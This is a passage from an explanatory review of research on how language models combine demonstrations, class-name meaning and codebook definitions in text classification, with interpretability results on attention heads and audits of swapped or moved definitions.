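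The models failed on some rules, such as whether a word's length was odd or even or what its third letter was, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. The researchers could not find these classes in the residual stream at the end of the prompt with a linear method. When they added the missing class information by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. So these models seem to succeed with "foo" and "bar" only when they already make the distinction as they read the texts, rather than learning a new one from the prompt.

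### Splitting the margin into demonstrations and word meaning

Gao and Gao next used four familiar distinctions, such as animals versus food. Each prompt came in versions with arbitrary labels, real names and reversed names. They scored the reversed version by the label that the demonstrations supported. As in the simple sum described for reversed labels, the margin is $R + P$ with real names and $R - P$ with reversed names, where $R$ follows the demonstrations and $P$ follows word meaning. Therefore

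$$R = \frac{M_{\text{real}} + M_{\text{reversed}}}{2} \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{real}} - M_{\text{reversed}}}{2}$$

Across the three models, $R$ was about 2.7 to 2.9 nats and $P$ about 2.2 to 2.7, so the two nearly cancel when the names are reversed. With real names, Qwen's margin of 5.40 corresponds to a 99.5% probability for the correct label over its rival. With reversed names, its margin of 0.35 corresponds to a 59% probability for the demonstrated label.

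The following table gives average margins in nats for four sizes of Qwen3. The last column uses "foo" and "bar".

| Weights | Real names | Reversed names | $R$ | $P$ | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 1.62 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 2.43 |

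The last column is lower than $R$ at every model size, which means the demonstrations contribute less when the labels are arbitrary. For the 4-billion model, replacing real names with "foo" and "bar" lowers the margin by 3.78 nats, but word meaning accounts for only 2.52 of them. The other third is lost because the demonstrations contribute less. So the drop in the margin overstates the label prior as measured by $P$, even though the margin avoids the ceiling effects of accuracy.

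One reason is that more heads can copy a real word. When only the heads found with arbitrary labels were kept, a quarter to a half of $R$ remained. Gao and Gao then found 110 more heads in Qwen, mostly readers and brakes, that mattered for words but hardly for symbols. Keeping these as well preserved almost all of $R$, which fell by 0.16 nats from 2.87, while keeping a random set of heads preserved none of it.

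The origin of $P$ is less clear. The researchers place it outside the lookup and conclude that it enters in the late layers. Removing the MLPs outside their list caused a drop of 3.8 nats with real names but 1.1 with symbols. Removing unlisted late heads raised $P$ by about 2 nats, so those heads normally lower it. These experiments show that MLPs matter more when labels have meaning, but they don't trace the meaning step by step the way the patching experiments trace the label lookup.

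The split assumes that each part is equally strong with real and reversed names. Suppose the demonstrations add 3.9 nats when the names agree with them but only 1.9 when the names contradict them, and word meaning shifts the margin by 1.5 nats in both cases. The margins are then 5.4 and 0.4, and the formulas give $R = 2.9$ and $P = 2.5$. Here $P$ overstates the contribution of word meaning by 1 nat because the demonstrations have less effect when the names contradict them.

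$R$ can also include part of the names' effect. "Animal" and "food" indicate that the task is about topic, and they do so equally well when reversed. This raises both margins, so the calculation attributes it to the demonstrations. If a model is biased toward the word "animal" for every text, that bias is included in $P$ for any single query and cancels only in an average over equally many queries from each class.

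As models get larger, $R$ grows faster than $P$, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models follow reversed labels more. Gao and Gao emphasise the heads that suppress word meaning, whose summed effect rises from 1.7 to 4.0 nats. But the summed effect of the readers also rises with each increase in size, from 2.1 to 5.9 nats, and results from four models in one family can't establish which change is responsible. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B had much larger values than the base model, 7.30 for $R$ and 6.75 for $P$, but nearly the same ratio between them.

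### Separate heads for recognition and learning?

Yang and colleagues approached the question from the other end. They started with the two abilities and searched for heads that support each. Every label $y$ has a direction $w_y$ in the residual stream that raises its probability. For a head with output $a$, their scores are

$$\text{TR} = \lVert \text{Proj}_Y\, a \rVert \qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\text{TR}}$$

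where $\text{Proj}_Y$ keeps only the part of $a$ that lies among the directions of the demonstrated labels, and $y^*$ is the correct label. The task-recognition score, TR, is meant to find heads that raise the labels as a group. The task-learning score, TL, finds heads that favour the correct label over the others. (TR is not a pure measure, because a head that only separates the labels also has an output among those directions.)

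In tests with eight demonstrations on seven datasets with two to six classes, removing the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama 3 8B reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. Five other models, with up to 34 billion weights, behaved similarly.

With reversed labels, removing the learning heads raised accuracy, and removing the recognition heads still reduced it to nearly zero. The increase suggests that the learning heads had been steering the model towards the reversed labels. It doesn't show that the model then went back to the ordinary meaning of the names, because guessing would also have raised accuracy if it had been below chance.

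When Yang and colleagues replaced the class names with digits, removing the learning heads still hurt performance, but removing the recognition heads had little effect. They attribute this small effect to the change in the set of labels. Yet they found that recognition heads identified on film reviews mattered for other datasets with different class names, at least in the Llama models. Perhaps these heads mainly handle labels that are words. That would fit Gao and Gao's finding that models use some heads for real-word labels that hardly matter for symbols, although neither study tested this explanation.

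In both accounts, some heads extract the class of the query, and other heads, generally deeper in the model, collect information from the demonstrated labels. The accounts differ on what these label-reading heads do. Yang and colleagues say they mainly make all the demonstrated labels more likely, while Gao and Gao say they select the matching one.

Both descriptions could be true of the same heads. A single reader head favours matching labels by only 0.2 to 0.4 nats, so when the classes are equally common, 55% to 60% of its attention to labels goes to the matching ones. Such a head raises the scores of both labels, the correct one slightly more, and dozens of these small differences can add up to a clear answer. Both studies included Llama-3.2-3B, so comparing their lists of heads for that model would test this directly, but neither study did so.

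*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) makes a different distinction, between the type of task, such as matching names to sports, and particular pairs, such as Tim and basketball. Patching late MLP outputs transferred the type of task every time, and patching the whole residual stream transferred a particular pair 62% of the time. The residual stream includes the MLP outputs, and the two tests counted success differently, so these rates are weak evidence for two separate mechanisms. They do suggest that a search limited to attention heads could miss part of task recognition.

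Names such as "reader" and "learning head" may also overstate how general a head's role is. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion weights and found that head outputs did not cleanly transfer a computation to a different prompt, even when the heads passed the usual tests. Gao and Gao mostly patched between prompts that differed in only one place, which shows what a head contributes in those prompts but not that it does the same job in every prompt.

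### What changes with dozens of numbered labels

Gao and Gao studied short texts, mostly with two classes, in models of up to 8 billion weights, and their main tests used at most twelve demonstrations. Several of their predictions failed besides the one for 18 demonstrations. They expected removing seven heads that add most directly to the answer to lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but the measured drop was 0.16, and the true drop could be zero. They also expected training on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen the brakes, but it strengthened the readers instead.

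An intent-detection prompt with labels such as "Class 41" differs from Gao and Gao's prompts in ways that affect every step. The first difference is the form of the label. Nearly all of their labels were single tokens, and in the two-token exception the model stored the class at the first token. Labels like "Class 41" all start with the same token, so copying that token doesn't identify the class. The model would have to store or find the class at the digits, and nobody has tested whether it does. The repeated word "Class" might also trigger the repeat signal even if no number occurred twice.

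The number of classes also matters. One direction in the residual stream can separate two classes, but 64 intents need a key that carries much more information. Gao and Gao tested up to six classes. The most selective attention heads put 60% to 80% of their attention on matching labels with two classes, but only about 45% with six. The formula can't be extended to 64 classes, because it already failed when the prompt grew from 12 to 18 demonstrations.

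Models may also change their method when a prompt contains many pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models lists of facts such as "Ann loves pie" and asked who loved what. Earlier studies with two or three facts found that models retrieve the answer by its position in the list. In lists of twenty, position worked well at the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. There, the models relied more on the content of the facts. A mechanism found with a few pairs may therefore be only part of what a model uses with dozens.

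Text similarity could also matter more. When Zhao and colleagues included the query itself, with a wrong label, among twelve demonstrations, models mostly repeated that label on two tasks they did not seem to recognise, classifying question types and emotions. Larger models did so more often. In retrieval prompts the closest match often comes last, where the brakes would work against its label. Repeating Milios and colleagues' resampling test with numbered labels, and measuring margins as Gao and Gao did, would show how much a model relies on such matches.

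## What happens when the prompt also defines the classes?

A prompt can define "foo" directly, with a line such as "foo: the guest was pleased with the stay". Social scientists who classify texts often write such definitions for every class, which gives the model a third source of information besides the class names and the demonstrations. A test that varies only the names and the demonstrations can then miss what determines the answer. High accuracy with "Class 7" may come from the written definition of that class. With real names, a model may stay accurate even if it ignores the definitions.

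The definitions usually come from a codebook, a document that tells human coders how to sort texts. It clarifies class names that could be read in more than one way. Halterman and Keith give the example of "liberal", which in Australian politics can refer to the Liberal Party, a conservative party. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2026) warn that researchers who use language models are tempted to skip writing definitions, since they can get labels without them.

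### Generic and exchanged names in a codebook

Halterman and Keith ran the fullest early tests in their study of political science codebooks, published in *Political Analysis*. They used BFRS, a 12-class dataset of political violence in Pakistan. For each class, the codebook gives a name, a short definition, clarifications, and usually an example that fits and one that doesn't. A riot, for instance, is a violent clash between sizeable groups or a crowd that turns violent. But students fighting the police count as a "violent political demonstration".

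The prompt contained the whole codebook and one report. In one test, the researchers replaced the class names with generic labels such as "LABEL_1" and left the definitions alone. In another, they kept the real names but attached each to a different definition. A model that applied the definitions would score the same in both tests as with the ordinary codebook. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did worse in both, though the results appear in a chart, so only their direction is clear. With the ordinary codebook, the two models had modest weighted F1 scores (the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) of 0.53 and 0.57.

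The models could find the definitions in the prompt. Both did well when Halterman and Keith gave them a definition copied word for word from the codebook and asked for the class name. They had difficulty applying a definition to a new report, or following it when the class name suggested something else.

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the codebook, but the results are hard to interpret because they differ between two versions of the study. In the first version, from July 2024, Mistral-7B scored 0.54 with the full codebook and 0.51 with the names alone, so the definitions seemed to matter little. In the published version, the scores were 0.53 and 0.29. Removing a reminder to answer only with a valid label did not lower the score in the first version but lowered it by 11 points in the second, so the format of the answers may explain part of the difference. Still, in the published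 version, Mistral scored 0.20 with only names and definitions, below its 0.29 with names alone, which suggests that it made poor use of the definitions.

### Moving the definitions to other names

Mishra and colleagues turned the exchanged-names test into an audit that sorts individual answers. If class $j$ has the name $\ell_j$ and the definition $d_j$, the altered codebook is

$$\mathcal{D}_\pi = \{(\ell_{\pi(j)}, d_j)\}, \qquad \pi(j) \neq j \text{ for every } j$$

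so every definition gets the name of another class. For a text that human coders put in class $j$, the answer $\ell_j$ matches the original mapping and $\ell_{\pi(j)}$ matches the definitions. The model might also give some other valid name, or an invalid answer.

They used BFRS and the two other datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared. CCC contains reports of protests in the United States, and the Manifesto corpus contains sentences from party platforms sorted by policy. Mistral-7B classified 1,000 texts from each dataset under ten rearrangements, without demonstrations. The table gives average percentages of answers.

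| Dataset | Classes | Original mapping | Moved definitions | Another valid name | Invalid | Definition matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 8 | 55.80 | 10.75 | 32.35 | 1.10 | 6.2 |
| BFRS | 12 | 20.93 | 12.87 | 65.34 | 0.86 | 7.1 |
| Manifesto | 49 | 30.25 | 3.24 | 57.94 | 8.57 | 1.3 |

The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share expected by chance. If the model's answers were unrelated to where the definitions moved, about one in $J-1$ of its valid answers outside the original mapping would match the moved definition, where $J$ is the number of classes. For CCC, this gives (10.75 + 32.35)/7 = 6.2%. The observed shares are roughly twice the chance level and, given the variation between rearrangements, about three standard errors or more above it. So a few of the model's answers followed the definitions to their new names.

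Moving the definitions did more to disrupt the original mapping. With the ordinary codebook, Mistral's weighted F1 on BFRS was about 55%, but after the definitions moved, only 21% of its answers matched the original mapping. A model that ignored the definitions would have kept its usual accuracy. On CCC, the F1 had been about 64%, and 56% of the answers still matched the original mapping after the move. Mishra and colleagues suggest that CCC's result is explained by its small number of classes and informative names such as "rally" and "march".

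Three other models gave the same ordering on every dataset in a smaller test with 200 texts and one rearrangement. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, matched the moved definitions in 24.5% of cases on both CCC and BFRS, but never on Manifesto, where 49.5% of its answers matched the original mapping. At least in this comparison, even the largest model did not use the definitions reliably.

### Fine-tuning strengthens the old mapping

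Training a model on a codebook's own data might teach it to apply that codebook. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset's human-labelled texts, then repeated the audit with the same texts and rearrangements. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Dataset | Matches with the original mapping | Matches with the moved definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
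| Mistral-7B | CCC | +10.81 | −3.92 |
| Mistral-7B | BFRS | +29.44 | −0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | Manifesto | +7.78 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CCC | +9.93 | −2.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BFRS | +18.96 | +1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Manifesto | +4.63 | +1.96 |

Fine-tuning improved ordinary F1 and increased matches with the original mapping in all six cases, but it reliably increased matches with the definitions only for Llama on Manifesto. A researcher who looked only at F1 would see the improvement but miss that the model would be harder to redirect with a revised codebook.

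This result is predictable because each name kept the same definition throughout training. The model could therefore reduce its errors by learning which texts get which name, without using the definitions. Symbol tuning had avoided this problem by changing the labels from prompt to prompt. Mishra and colleagues did not try a similar method, which would switch the definitions between names during training.

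A result in the first version of Halterman and Keith's paper fits this explanation. Training Mistral on BFRS raised its F1 on that dataset from 0.54 to as much as 0.76 but left its CCC score unchanged. Training on CCC lowered its BFRS score to between 0.44 and 0.48. The model had learned one dataset's answers rather than a general skill of following codebooks.

Mishra and colleagues caution that a model's agreement with a mapping does not show what inside the model caused it. Before fine-tuning, an answer that matches the original mapping could come from the meaning of the class name or from a word that appears in both the name and the text. After fine-tuning, it could also come from associations between texts and names that the model learned in training. The audit does not distinguish between these causes.

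### Retrieved examples do most of the work

Mishra and colleagues next added demonstrations, using the 8 training texts most similar to each query for Manifesto, 10 for CCC and 20 for BFRS. They compared the results with a nearest-neighbour vote among the same texts. These are the weighted F1 test scores (percent) for Mistral-7B with the original mapping.

| Dataset | Codebook only | Demonstrations only | Codebook and demonstrations | Nearest-neighbour vote |
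|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto | 40.4 | 55.5 | 55.1 | 51.5 |
| CCC | 65.8 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 64.9 |
| BFRS | 54.8 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 76.0 |

On Manifesto, adding demonstrations to the codebook raised the score by 14.7 points. The vote, which uses no language model and no definitions, recovers

$$\frac{51.5 - 40.4}{55.1 - 40.4} \approx 75\%$$

of that gain. Across the development and test sets, the figure was 74% to 75% for Manifesto and 88% to 93% for BFRS. The gain on CCC was too small for a meaningful ratio. Similarity was essential: with randomly chosen demonstrations, the Manifesto score was 39.6, slightly below the score for the codebook alone.

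This supports the copying account of how models use demonstrations, but the ratio compares scores, not individual answers, and Mistral did not always repeat the vote. On the Manifesto development set, when all the retrieved texts had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral 83.1%, so Mistral must have given a different answer from the vote in more than a tenth of these cases. Mistral contributed most where the neighbours disagreed. In the quarter of texts where the two leading labels had the most even support, it was right 47.6% of the time and the vote 28.9%.

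When the prompt already included demonstrations, adding the codebook did not improve Mistral's score. For Llama 3.3 70B, the codebook lowered the score from 61.0 to 57.0 on Manifesto and from 68.5 to 63.9 on CCC. But as with names and demonstrations, a source that doesn't improve accuracy may only be redundant, so testing whether the model uses it requires prompts in which the sources conflict.

### Setting definitions against demonstrations

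In the crossed design, Mishra and colleagues swapped two class names in each dataset: "protest" and "rally" in CCC, "assassination" and "terrorism" in BFRS, and support for welfare and for environmentalism in Manifesto. They could swap the names in the definitions, the demonstration labels, or both, always with the same retrieved texts. Each cell below gives the test F1 for Mistral-7B, then for Llama 3.3 70B.

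| Definitions | Demonstration labels | Scored against | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original mapping | 55.1 / 57.0 | 67.7 / 63.9 | 77.4 / 80.6 |
| Original | Exchanged | Original mapping | 46.6 / 54.3 | 51.5 / 56.6 | 45.5 / 43.0 |
| Exchanged | None shown | Exchanged mapping | 32.5 / 42.0 | 34.9 / 47.0 | 24.5 / 56.2 |
| Exchanged | Original | Exchanged mapping | 41.5 / 43.3 | 22.1 / 27.9 | 37.0 / 39.2 |
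| Exchanged | Exchanged | Exchanged mapping | 52.9 / 56.3 | 56.7 / 59.7 | 73.9 / 79.3 |

The datasets are not directly comparable because the exchanged pair covers about 87% of the CCC texts, 51% of BFRS and 18% of Manifesto. On Manifesto, a model could ignore the exchange and still get most of its usual score.

The last two rows differ only in the demonstration labels. When the labels matched the exchanged definitions, scores rose by 11 to 40 points, so the models could use familiar names in the wrong sense if the examples did too. Mishra and colleagues found the same when they reassigned every definition in the codebook. With the original demonstration labels, Mistral almost never matched the new mapping, and its F1 was 2.1 to 2.5. With relabelled demonstrations, its F1 reached 48.5 on Manifesto, 49.7 on CCC and 70.4 on BFRS.

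But a model could reach those scores without reading a definition. On the fully rearranged mapping, a nearest-neighbour vote would still score 51.5, 64.9 and 76.0, which is higher than Mistral on all three datasets. The improvement shows how strongly the demonstrations affect the answer, but it can't show that the definitions helped.

The better evidence that the model uses the definitions is how much they help it keep the original mapping when the demonstration labels are swapped. The next table shows how many F1 points Llama 3.3 70B lost when the researchers swapped the two labels in three kinds of prompt.

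| Dataset | Demonstrations only | With a list of class names | With the codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto | 14.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| CCC | 31.4 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| BFRS | 40.7 | 40.6 | 37.6 |

The codebook reduced the loss from wrong demonstrations on Manifesto and CCC, even though it had lowered the score on both when the demonstrations were correct. But much of this protection came from listing the class names alone, and on CCC the definitions added little. On BFRS, with 20 close examples in the prompt, neither the list nor the codebook made much difference. For Mistral, the codebook gave no more protection than the list on Manifesto, but somewhat more on the other two datasets.

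Mishra and colleagues also tested label obfuscation in this design. When they exchanged the definitions but not the demonstrations, the class names and the demonstrations both opposed the definitions. Replacing the familiar names with neutral identifiers left only the demonstrations in opposition. On CCC, this raised agreement with the definitions from 22.1 to 48.0 for Mistral and from 27.9 to 45.4 for Llama. On BFRS, agreement rose by only about 3 points for either model. Everyday words such as "protest" had apparently kept the models from following the definitions on CCC, while on BFRS the demonstrations were enough to do so by themselves. Removing the meaning of the names raised the score here because that meaning had supported the answer that counted as wrong.

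### Definitions that move a boundary

Attaching the definition of a protest to the word "rally", like fully reversing the labels, is a more drastic change than real codebooks usually make. Mishra and colleagues note that their audit does not test whether a model can learn a new boundary for a category.

Halterman and Keith tested whether models follow a very simple boundary rule. They added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document mentions an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. They tested four versions, with neither change, each change alone, and both together. Only the version with both should lose its original label. A model must answer all four correctly, so it cannot pass by always reacting to elephants or always ignoring them. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B both did poorly. Models also had trouble with real exclusions. In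 one case, Mistral labelled a sentence about education funding as support for welfare and suggested education as an alternative, although the codebook excludes education from the welfare category.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied more realistic changes of scope. They asked nine models whether a text was toxic, hateful or offensive, and sometimes supplied a definition from a different dataset. For example, a definition of hate speech requires an attack on someone's identity, while one for gaming covers any disruptive behaviour. The borrowed definitions systematically shifted the models' answers. This qualifies the results from moved definitions, because a model may respond to a definition that adjusts a familiar concept but resist one that contradicts the name. The models' reported confidence stayed about the same, so researchers could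 not use it to detect a wrong definition.

Correct instructions had limited power to fix mistakes. Casanova and colleagues first asked for an answer with only the task name, then added definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts, and measured

$$\text{rescue rate} = P(\text{correct with the longer prompt} \mid \text{wrong with the task name only})$$

The rate was 34.8%. With two possible labels, any switch corrects an error, so in most of these cases the model did not switch. Errors made with high confidence were especially persistent. Some of them may be errors in the human labels, though. When Halterman and Keith read samples from their three datasets, they disagreed with the human coders on 4% to 10% of texts.

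A rescue rate also does not count the correct answers that a longer prompt turns into errors. If a model gets 80 of 100 texts right, correcting 34.8% of its 20 errors gains about 7 answers. But if the same prompt turns a tenth of the 80 correct answers into errors, the model loses 8, and accuracy falls. Casanova and colleagues therefore measure these new errors too.

They also found that models tended to be more accurate when their own definition of the concept was already close to the codebook's. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Within the same dataset, similarity and accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.41 over 54 pairs of models and datasets. That corresponds to about 17% of the remaining variance, so similarity is a rough guide for choosing a model, and the model's labels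 still need checking. Three measures of whether a model had memorised the texts showed no such positive relationship with accuracy.

The benefit of definitions also depends on the field. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) compared expert, model-written, altered and swapped definitions. It found that definitions could improve accuracy, but models often relied on their own understanding instead, particularly in general tasks. Specialised tasks benefited more, perhaps because pretraining fixes the meanings of their class names less firmly.

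In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap between accuracy and adherence to the codebook. Their models classified what one political actor did to another. Adding explanations and coding rules to the category names raised the average F1 score, but the answers were unreliable when the researchers reordered the codebook, replaced the category names with generic ones or swapped names between definitions. A model that scores higher with definitions therefore may not follow them when they change.

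Most of this evidence comes from fairly small or older models. The models Mishra and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer with a label in at most 30 tokens. That limit left little room to check a text against each clause of a definition. Checking each clause might help most with exclusions, such as the one for education.
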